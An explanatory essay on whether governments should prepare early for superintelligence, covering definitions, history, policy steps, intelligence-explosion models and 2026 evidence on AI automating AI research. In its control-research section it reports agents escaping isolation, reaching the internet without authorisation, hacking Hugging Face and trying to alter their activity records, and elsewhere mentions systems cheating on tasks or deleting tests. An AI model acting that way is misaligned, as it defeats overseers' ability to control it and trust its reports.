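# Whether governments should engage with superintelligence risk before such systems are near

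## What would it mean to involve governments early?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet. Some researchers, company leaders and officials think governments should prepare well before it arrives, because it could be dangerous and a government that waits until the danger is obvious may have no time left to act. Others think early involvement wastes effort on a technology nobody yet understands, locks in bad rules, or pushes countries into a race.

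For most of its history this dispute concerned machines that seemed decades away, but by December 2026 they no longer seem so far off, and governments have begun to act. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, report in the policy paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take a human expert hours or days. The same systems still disobey instructions, cheat on some tasks and fail at others.

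People on the two sides often mean different things by the same words. "Involvement" can mean anything from reading a report to taking over a company, and "early" can mean many years ahead or far enough ahead to leave time to write a law.

### The terms

A chess program can beat every living player but can't do anything else. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in biology, law, engineering and military planning at once. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The definition doesn't specify how such a system would be built.

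Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. An AGI could learn a computer-based job, such as bookkeeping, programming or paralegal work, about as well as a new employee would. Definitions differ slightly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, counts a system as AGI if it can do *most* cognitive work as well as humans.

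Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then contributes more to the next round. Suppose a model finds a cheaper way to train models. Its developer uses the method to train a successor that is better at finding such methods, so the next gain comes sooner. Chan and colleagues point out that computer chips have long had a similar loop, since better chips power the tools for designing chips. AI may differ because chip design still needs human engineers, whereas AI systems might take over a growing share of AI research and eventually all of it. If the loop squeezed years of AI progress into months or less, the result would be an intelligence explosion. Self-improvement does not guarantee one, because each round might yield less than the round before.

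Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. For example, a system told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests, and alignment researchers try to build one that fixes the program instead. Bostrom's best-known illustration shows the same problem on a larger scale, with a superintelligence told to maximise paperclip production turning the whole Earth into a paperclip factory.

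Control research looks for ways to keep AI systems under human oversight even if alignment has failed and their goals are wrong, for instance by running them on isolated computers, monitoring what they do and keeping a way to stop them. Chan and colleagues describe a case from 2026 in which isolation failed. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 internal agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) to work on hacking exercises, each supposedly cut off from the others. Without being superintelligent, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. The difference between control and alignment research matters in practice for governments because an inspector can check whether a developer has isolated a system far more easily than whether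 the system has the right goals.

### Where the idea came from

People worried about machines taking over before computers existed. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which Luke Muehlhauser published under the name lukeprog (2012), includes a timeline that begins with the English writer Samuel Butler. In 1863, Butler argued that machines would one day rule the world and that people should destroy all of them first, so the earliest policy proposal in the timeline is a total ban.

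In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing said he expected machines to outstrip human powers before long once they began to think. He concluded that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control."

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machine intelligence could grow rapidly. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. That is too strong, because each machine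 might be only slightly better than the last or take a long time to design. Most of the modern argument about self-improvement concerns how large the improvements would be and how long they would take.

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good adds that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) put more emphasis on the dangers and proposed an association for dealing with them. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good argues that even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon is small, the repercussions would be so enormous that it is "not too early to entertain the possibility." Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

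Small groups took up the subject only from about 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which first aimed to build safe advanced AI and later worked on the dangers. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), its final report, records that it closed in 2024. These groups worked mostly apart from governments, in the Singularity Institute's case partly because it doubted that anyone could enforce a restrictive treaty. Officials rarely sought their views. The astronomer Martin Rees, who also wrote on catastrophic risk, placed the leading prophets of runaway machine intelligence at or beyond "the visionary fringe". Burden and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, call that scepticism perfectly reasonable for its time, because the early arguments had neither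 a formal framework nor observations behind them.

### From paying attention to taking over

Government engagement is any deliberate involvement by a state. It comes in steps, which run roughly from the cheap and reversible to the drastic.

At the lowest level of involvement, officials follow the subject, brief ministers and perhaps run a war game that simulates an intelligence explosion. Gathering information goes a little further, because someone has to commission the evidence. The clearest example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026). Nations at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England mandated the report series, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The report aims to inform policy but makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian government's page on it notes.

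A government can also fund alignment and control research through grants, prizes, tax incentives or free computing time. It can build state capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, information and legal powers that let it act competently. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors inside some AI companies, and cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model. Building state capacity doesn't settle any decision about AI, but a government without it has to rely on what the companies tell it when it makes those decisions later.

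Binding rules could require developers to report how far AI has automated their research, to have certain safety measures in place before continuing, or to limit how much capabilities rise in a given period. Deliberately limiting the speed of the most advanced development is called pacing. A government could go further and prohibit anyone from building systems above some level. It could also take over development by absorbing private efforts into its own project.

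Accepting one of these steps does not commit anyone to the next. Casper and Mindermann call for more public and private investment in safety research, but describe their document as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three of the company's leaders expected that the world would eventually need an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect and restrict any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing resources. They also raised the possibility of a joint project that major governments would set up and many existing efforts would join. Yet they opposed licences and audits for weaker models, and they rejected a complete halt, arguing that it would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail. They therefore accepted strict rules and considered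 something close to a government takeover, but rejected prohibition, the step between the two. OpenAI had an obvious interest in somebody building superintelligence, so its statement is poor evidence about which steps are wise, though it does show that people can accept some steps and reject others.

People also have different reasons for stopping at each step. Someone might favor funding research but oppose rules, because regulators have to define what they are regulating, while funders can leave that open. Someone comfortable with rules may still think a ban is unenforceable, and a supporter of a ban may fear most that one government will have sole possession of the technology.

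The order is only approximate, because getting information from a company that declines to share it takes a binding rule. Chan and colleagues argue that most of the data on automated AI research exists only inside the companies, that existing reporting laws do not adequately cover it, and that voluntary disclosure is patchy. Anyone who wants governments to be informed but objects to every binding rule therefore has to settle for what the companies volunteer.

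### Near in years, in capability, or in lead time

Whether governments should act before superintelligence is "near" depends on what the word means.

"Near" usually means near in years. OpenAI was thinking in years in 2023 when it said that AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. A system can also be near in capability, meaning that existing systems lack only a few of its abilities. A system can be near in one sense but not the other. If the last few abilities are hard to develop, a system that looks almost finished could remain decades away, while in an intelligence explosion a wide gap in ability might close in months.

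Danger can also be near relative to the lead time of policy, which is the time between deciding to build an institution, rule or treaty and having it work. If superintelligence is 12 years away and a treaty with working inspections takes 15 years to negotiate and put into practice, the treaty will arrive three years too late even if governments start now, though 12 years may feel remote. If superintelligence is three years away and a reporting rule takes one year, the government has two years to spare.

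If *T* is the time until the danger arrives and *L* is the lead time of a measure, the latest safe moment to begin is *T* − *L* years from now. Nobody knows *T*, but a government can ask how likely it is to be smaller than *L*. For a slow measure, even a modest chance of early arrival makes that probability uncomfortably high. Waiting for a warning sign works only if the sign appears at least *L* years before the danger, which Chan and colleagues doubt would happen. They expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, while legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. They propose preparing in advance and activating the preparations as evidence comes in.

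Lead time, or how long a government needs to prepare, matters most here because a government cannot work out when to start from a date or a capability score alone. The advice to wait until superintelligence is near is flawed because the government could then have less time left than it needs to prepare.

Each measure has its own lead time, so the same danger can be distant relative to the time needed to brief a minister but near relative to the time needed to negotiate a treaty. In an emergency, legislatures sometimes pass in weeks what would otherwise take years, so a sceptic can fairly argue that estimates based on ordinary politics are too long. But an emergency does less to speed up training inspectors or inventing a way to verify what happens inside a foreign data centre.

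### The argument as four premises

The case for early engagement rests on four claims, and a person can reject it by rejecting any one of them.

The risk has to be real, meaning that superintelligence is possible and could cause grave harm. The harm that gets the most attention is loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the definition from Bengio and colleagues, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Chan and colleagues add that change might happen faster than society can adapt, and that whoever held such a system might outsmart every institution meant to check them. The risk could therefore remain even if researchers solve alignment, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence could still use it to get around those institutions.

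A further premise is that the danger may arrive before institutions are ready. Because the premise is only that this may happen, a sceptic who rejects it needs good grounds for thinking that superintelligence is far off or that institutions can adapt quickly, not just doubts about the early forecasts.

The case for involving governments early also assumes that they can do something useful in advance. For a distant technology, this can hold for modest steps such as funding research even when it fails for rules. An official who read Good in 1965 and believed every word could have paid for research, or started the association that Good would want five years later. But Good also guessed that the machine might consist of artificial neurons linked by tiny radio transmitters, and an inspectorate built around that guess would have spent decades looking for the wrong thing.

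Finally, government involvement must do more good than harm. Muehlhauser quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that any major nation led by a superior machine intelligence would come to dominate the world, and that this alone guaranteed that some state would try to build one. On that view, a government that grasped the importance of superintelligence would join the competition to build it. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to act urgently, concede that a badly designed mechanism for slowing research could let a government hold back every company except one it favoured.

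The argument for early action depends on all four premises. If each were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 41%. Defenders of early action can reply, as Good did in 1970, that even a small chance of something enormous deserves attention. This is a good reply to doubts about whether and when superintelligence will come, but a much weaker one to doubts about government itself, because if official involvement might start a race or give a state unchecked power, the same enormous stakes count against it. How much they count against it depends on what the government does. Commissioning a scientific report risks little, even if the report proves useless, but a government that takes over the development of superintelligence could itself become the danger.

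## Can AI improve itself into superintelligence?

When I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion in 1965, nobody could measure how much each generation of machines would improve the next. Researchers now have equations for this effect and some data. The size of the effect matters for how long governments would have to prepare, because if it is large, AI could go from research assistant to far beyond human ability within months.

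### The disagreement in 2008

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky expected that some project would eventually build a system that could improve its own design and go from unremarkable to vastly superhuman in weeks or even hours. He argued that a self-reinforcing process tends either to die out or to accelerate rapidly, and that steadier growth would require a very fine balance of returns.

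Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could speed up economic growth enormously, but doubted that a single team could leave everyone else behind. He thought intelligence consists of many separate pieces of know-how, which different organisations discover and then copy or buy from one another, so the gains would spread through the economy.

So far, the spread of AI looks more like Hanson's picture. Several companies are close together at the front, and Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. But if the leader sped up tenfold and its rivals did not, it would make more than three years of progress, at today's pace, in those four months. Hanson's picture could therefore still prove wrong if the self-improvement loop turns out to be strong.

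### How the loop works

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, by which they mean the data, algorithms, code and working methods that go into AI. Better chips also help, but factories often take years to produce them, whereas a developer can use a better model for research almost at once.

As AI systems learn to do research tasks, they enlarge the research workforce, since a developer can run many copies at once. The larger workforce finds improvements that make the next systems cheaper to run or more capable, which enlarges the workforce again.

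The first expansion of the AI research workforce could be huge. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate around 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On one benchmark of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would amount to 20 million researcher-days of work every day. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that systems as good as expert researchers will cost about as much to run as today's models, and nobody knows whether they will.

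After that, the workforce would grow through efficiency alone. If software improvements halve the computing power that one automated researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Chan and colleagues expect that, at the current pace of such improvements, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold over months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

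### The mathematics

Working against all this, ideas get harder to find. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping progress at a steady rate has taken more and more researchers. To weigh that against the growing workforce, Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists apply to innovation in general. Let *S* be the quality of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour (*L* no longer stands for lead time here). Then:

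growth rate of *S* = constant × *L*^λ × *S*^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the growth rate. If λ is less than 1, some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate the same workforce can achieve.

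If AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. *L* therefore grows in proportion to *S*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *S*^(λ−β). This equals *S*^(β(r−1)), where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

If β = 1 and r is 1.2, software grows about 1.58 times as fast after a tenfold improvement, and about 2.5 times as fast as it did originally after a second. If r is 0.8, its growth rate falls to 0.63 times the original and then to 0.4 times. Software keeps improving even when r is below 1, but each tenfold improvement takes longer than the last. At r = 1 the growth rate stays constant, which is the fine balance that Yudkowsky thought unlikely.

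The step from *S* to *L* is safe only if "quality" means how cheaply a system runs. If it means how capable the system is, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out that the equation describes an explosion of labour, in which the researchers multiply without getting any cleverer. Many mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would have. Ord treats the equation as a rough lower bound, since a developer can always make its systems smarter as well as cheaper.

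### How large is r?

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured output using estimates of how fast each field's software has improved, and research input by the number of papers each field published per year. If input doubles while software efficiency quadruples, r is 2.

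The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, the highest being for language models. The uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models ran from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1, but the intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extended well below 1.

Ho and Whitfill themselves have little confidence in these numbers. Counting papers in one field leaves out ideas from other fields. Language models, for instance, rely on residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also tried replacing the paper count with OpenAI's growth in staff and spending since late 2022, and the growth rates they give work out to an r just under 1. That estimate could be biased in either direction. Research outside the companies has probably grown more slowly than research inside them, so including it would raise r. But companies were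 also buying far more computing power throughout the period, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from that, which would make the estimate too high.

Chan and colleagues nevertheless work out what the central estimates would imply. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. They put the first doubling at 4.5 months. After nine doublings, about 17 months in, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

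A λ of 1.40 is odd, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time would more than double their output. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. Capping λ at 1 and keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23. That is still very fast, so the more important assumptions are that AI has already taken over all of the research, that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

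### Computing power

Researchers usually have to test ideas by training models, which takes computing power, or compute. In a software explosion, the number of researchers soars while the supply of compute stays roughly fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra research labor can replace extra compute. They gathered 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of staff and compute changed as wages changed relative to chip prices.

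The relevant quantity is the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of compute by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, adding many researchers leaves them waiting for compute.

Whitfill and Wu conclude that an intelligence explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below, but their two models produce one estimate on each side of 1. In the first, research uses raw compute, and σ is 2.58. In the second, research needs experiments close in size to the largest current AI models, and σ is about zero, so extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The estimates differ because chips became much cheaper relative to staff, but the largest AI models grew so fast that experiments near their size became more expensive relative to staff. More efficient algorithms don't help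 in the second model, because developers also use them to make the largest AI models bigger.

The data can't show which model is right. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong.

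A shortage of compute could also slow the loop without stopping it. Ho and Whitfill roughly estimate from OpenAI's spending that compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and labour for one third. That split would cut r to a third, bringing even their highest central estimate down from 1.9 to about 0.6. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example with a harder limit, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times, though that would still fit a year of progress at today's pace into about 12 days.

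Even a feedback loop that eventually slows down can be fast at first. Suppose λ and β are both 1, compute has the two-thirds share, and full automation multiplies research labour a thousandfold. Research effort then rises by the cube root of 1,000, which is ten, and progress becomes ten times as fast. Progress then slows because r is only a third, but it stays above its old pace until software has improved about 32-fold. That improvement takes about 15 months, compared with about three years at the recent rate of roughly threefold a year. So an r below 1 rules out runaway growth but still allows a burst that would be hard for any government to keep up with.

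Compute may also grow, because a company with better models earns more and can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in their model but expect it to work more slowly.

### Data and stubborn tasks

AI systems have learned mostly from text that people wrote, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have found a way around this limit. A model attempts problems, a computer checks the attempts, and the model learns from those that succeed. The same method suits much of AI research, because an AI system can change a training program, run it and measure whether it got faster. The method is slower in biology, where testing an attempt may take weeks in a laboratory.

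Tasks that AI cannot do yet may be a bigger obstacle. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if AI makes it infinitely efficient, training becomes only twice as efficient, and the gains stop until something improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

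*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology. It lets AI do more research with each chip, and it shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. Because research requires all of its tasks to be done, efficiency gains alone eventually leave progress limited by the human tasks. AI self-improvement can keep accelerating only if AI also keeps taking over those tasks.

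The evidence is thinnest on whether AI can improve itself into superintelligence. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of an AI system of that name, found that AI played a part in 713 of 739 research and development tasks, or 96.5%. AI mostly carried out the work and wrote it up, and much less often decided what to study. If choosing the question is the hard part of research, AI is much further from improving itself without human help than the 96.5% figure suggests.

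METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, tested how well AI models do research, using a contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1% cost roughly $2,500 in labour. METR let six models try to beat an already highly tuned version, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. AI was better value than people only on budgets of $3,300 at most. The test dates from July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released much stronger models since. The results still show why good scores on research benchmarks can mislead. METR (2026) warns that a system may solve textbook problems well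 and still be unable to improve code that experts have already polished.

### Long training runs

Some work takes time no matter how many researchers there are. Training a frontier model, for example, can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought adds that more efficient algorithms could make training runs and experiments progressively shorter. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much such methods can help.

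Ord shows that the length of each round of improvement matters more than the usual equations suggest. In those equations, software quality reaches infinity by a fixed date when r is above 1. This result assumes that feedback is continuous, so each tiny improvement instantly helps with the next. In practice, developers have to build, train and deploy a system before it can help. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

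In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff proposed a toy model of AI self-improvement. Suppose AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they achieve the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would take place by then. But if each doubling must take at least three months, for example, no more than four can happen in a year, and the total stays finite.

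Self-improvement could be very fast even if each round takes a minimum amount of time. Suppose that in every three-month round a system with ability *A* adds *A*² to its ability. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 within a year. Ord considers this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but never infinite, the default whenever rounds with such strong returns have a minimum length. It is clearly an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense of years of progress squeezed into months, but Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which a minimum round length rules out.

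If generation times are long, new models might appear no more often during an intelligence explosion than they do now, with each one much further ahead of the last. Ord warns that these larger jumps would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

### How much of the research AI does now

In January 2025, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic approved for use. By May 2026, they wrote over 80%. Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed by itself, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. This share is a better measure of progress toward self-improvement than the share of code, because a researcher who dictates every step to an AI system still limits how fast the work can go.

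OpenAI published its own account of research acceleration in September 2026, which Chan and colleagues count among the few such voluntary disclosures. They quote the company as saying that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. The increase is better evidence than an opinion poll because compute used for coding agents can't be used for experiments.

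Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes a more sceptical view of the companies' data. Forecasters often track the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Naam finds that on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google, AI manages much shorter tasks than benchmark trends predict. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those trends implied. Benchmarks favour well-defined tasks that a computer can mark, and much research doesn't fit that description. Naam's argument weakens the forecasts more than the case that AI can improve itself, since the systems are still getting better at real work.

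### Faster work and faster progress

AI can speed up researchers much more than it speeds up AI progress. The clearest evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet since October 2025 the capability scores of Anthropic's models had risen only about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

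METR treats the staff ratings as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls that people answered with little thought, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Programmers have misjudged the effect of AI before. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) cites a controlled trial in which AI models from early 2025 slowed down experienced developers, though more recent models appear to speed them up. Even accurate ratings would not show how much faster research as a whole is moving, because someone who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish.

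A near doubling of the pace is still a large change. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, though that figure is very uncertain. On those numbers, AI was adding roughly 70 or 80% to Anthropic's old rate of progress. This was more than some specialists had expected. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

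The evidence warrants caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't examine the evidence properly, since Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That is a reasonable excuse, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

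OpenAI has released a different measure, its models' loss during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. The models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Loss began to fall much faster in 2026.

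OpenAI attributes the steeper decline mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, so most of it is not a sign that an explosion is already under way. OpenAI adds, however, that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. The decline also stands out because the loss had barely moved in the preceding years. As thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, even though it was far more capable. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training, which pretraining loss does not capture. Ord has suggested that part of the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured the loss.

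Faster progress alone doesn't show that AI is driving its own improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of capability, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new technique can speed up progress for a while, whether people or AI invented it.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

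Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how strong the loop would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even with no additional staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They take r to be 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and they estimate that each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive (1% divided by 0.065).

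To see how close AI had come to self-sustaining improvement, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models 16 points apart. Over that gap, the productivity boost that staff reported rose from about nothing to fourfold, a compound rate of 9% per point. Even that is probably too high, since it relies on the engineers' own estimates and engineering is only part of research. On these figures the feedback loop was not yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger.

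Their answer is sensitive to r. If r were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would drop from 15% to about 8%, and the loop would already have crossed it. If a shortage of compute cut r to a third, each point would have to make research nearly 50% more productive. Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth, but the companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI labour.

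Crossing the threshold would not guarantee superintelligence either, because the loop requires only that AI gets better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid gains in programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, and slower gains elsewhere. Such a system could be far better than any human at designing algorithms but only ordinary at running a company or treating patients. It might then discover how to learn from much less data, and superhuman ability in other fields could follow quickly. If it did not, the world would have AI that is superhuman at the tasks most useful for building more AI and for breaking into computers well before it had superintelligence in the full sense.

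## Can anyone tell how near superintelligence is?

If governments could count on a clear warning, they could wait for it before engaging with superintelligence. The data on AI research don't provide one, because they are consistent with both a feedback loop that is about to become self-sustaining and one that will fade. People who study AI have argued for years over whether a clearer sign will ever appear.

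### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there will be no clear signal that such intelligence is near. He drew on a psychology experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were sitting. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students in a group tended to look round, see that everyone else seemed calm, and stay where they were. Yudkowsky thought they believed there was a fire but were afraid of looking foolish.

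Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* reprints a passage in which Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. People leave the building anyway when the alarm sounds, because each knows that everyone else has heard it and that nobody will lose face by going.

Yudkowsky expected many signs of progress toward AGI but no clear signal that it was near. He thought experts could explain away each advance, and that even leading scientists often think a technology is decades away five years before it arrives. Wilbur Wright, for example, guessed in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, then flew two years later. Anyone who proposes waiting until AGI is closer therefore has to name the event that would make them start work, and Yudkowsky doubted that they could.

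The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because people remember Wright's guess for being wrong and rarely collect the correct guesses about technologies that really were fifty years away. A reader on the discussion site MetaFilter objected in 2017 that AI had the opposite record, since people had been calling it ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. The history is therefore a reason not to rely on experts when they call AGI distant, but not a reason to think it is near.

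Events since then have borne out Yudkowsky's low opinion of expert foresight. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, says that in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, AI that good seemed decades away. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year.

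Yudkowsky was less right in predicting that no event would make it respectable to react. METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, came close to being such an event. Within days, several well-known forecasters brought their forecasts forward. Two weeks later, Croxton (2026) told readers of the military news site Defense One, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

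If METR's report was the warning, it may have come too late. The forecasters who took it most seriously expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. That would leave governments time to pass a reporting rule, but probably not to negotiate a treaty with working inspections.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The 40- to 60-minute interviews covered how AI might take over AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what could go wrong.

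Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path to it, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though 16 transcripts include technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power was the most frequently mentioned constraint.

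Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics were more likely to see obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. A former company researcher explained that people inside had watched the old objections fail one after another. Sceptics replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people who are optimistic about today's methods are more likely to take jobs at the companies using them. If he is right, some of the company researchers' confidence predates their jobs, so a government can't simply defer to the people closest to the technology.

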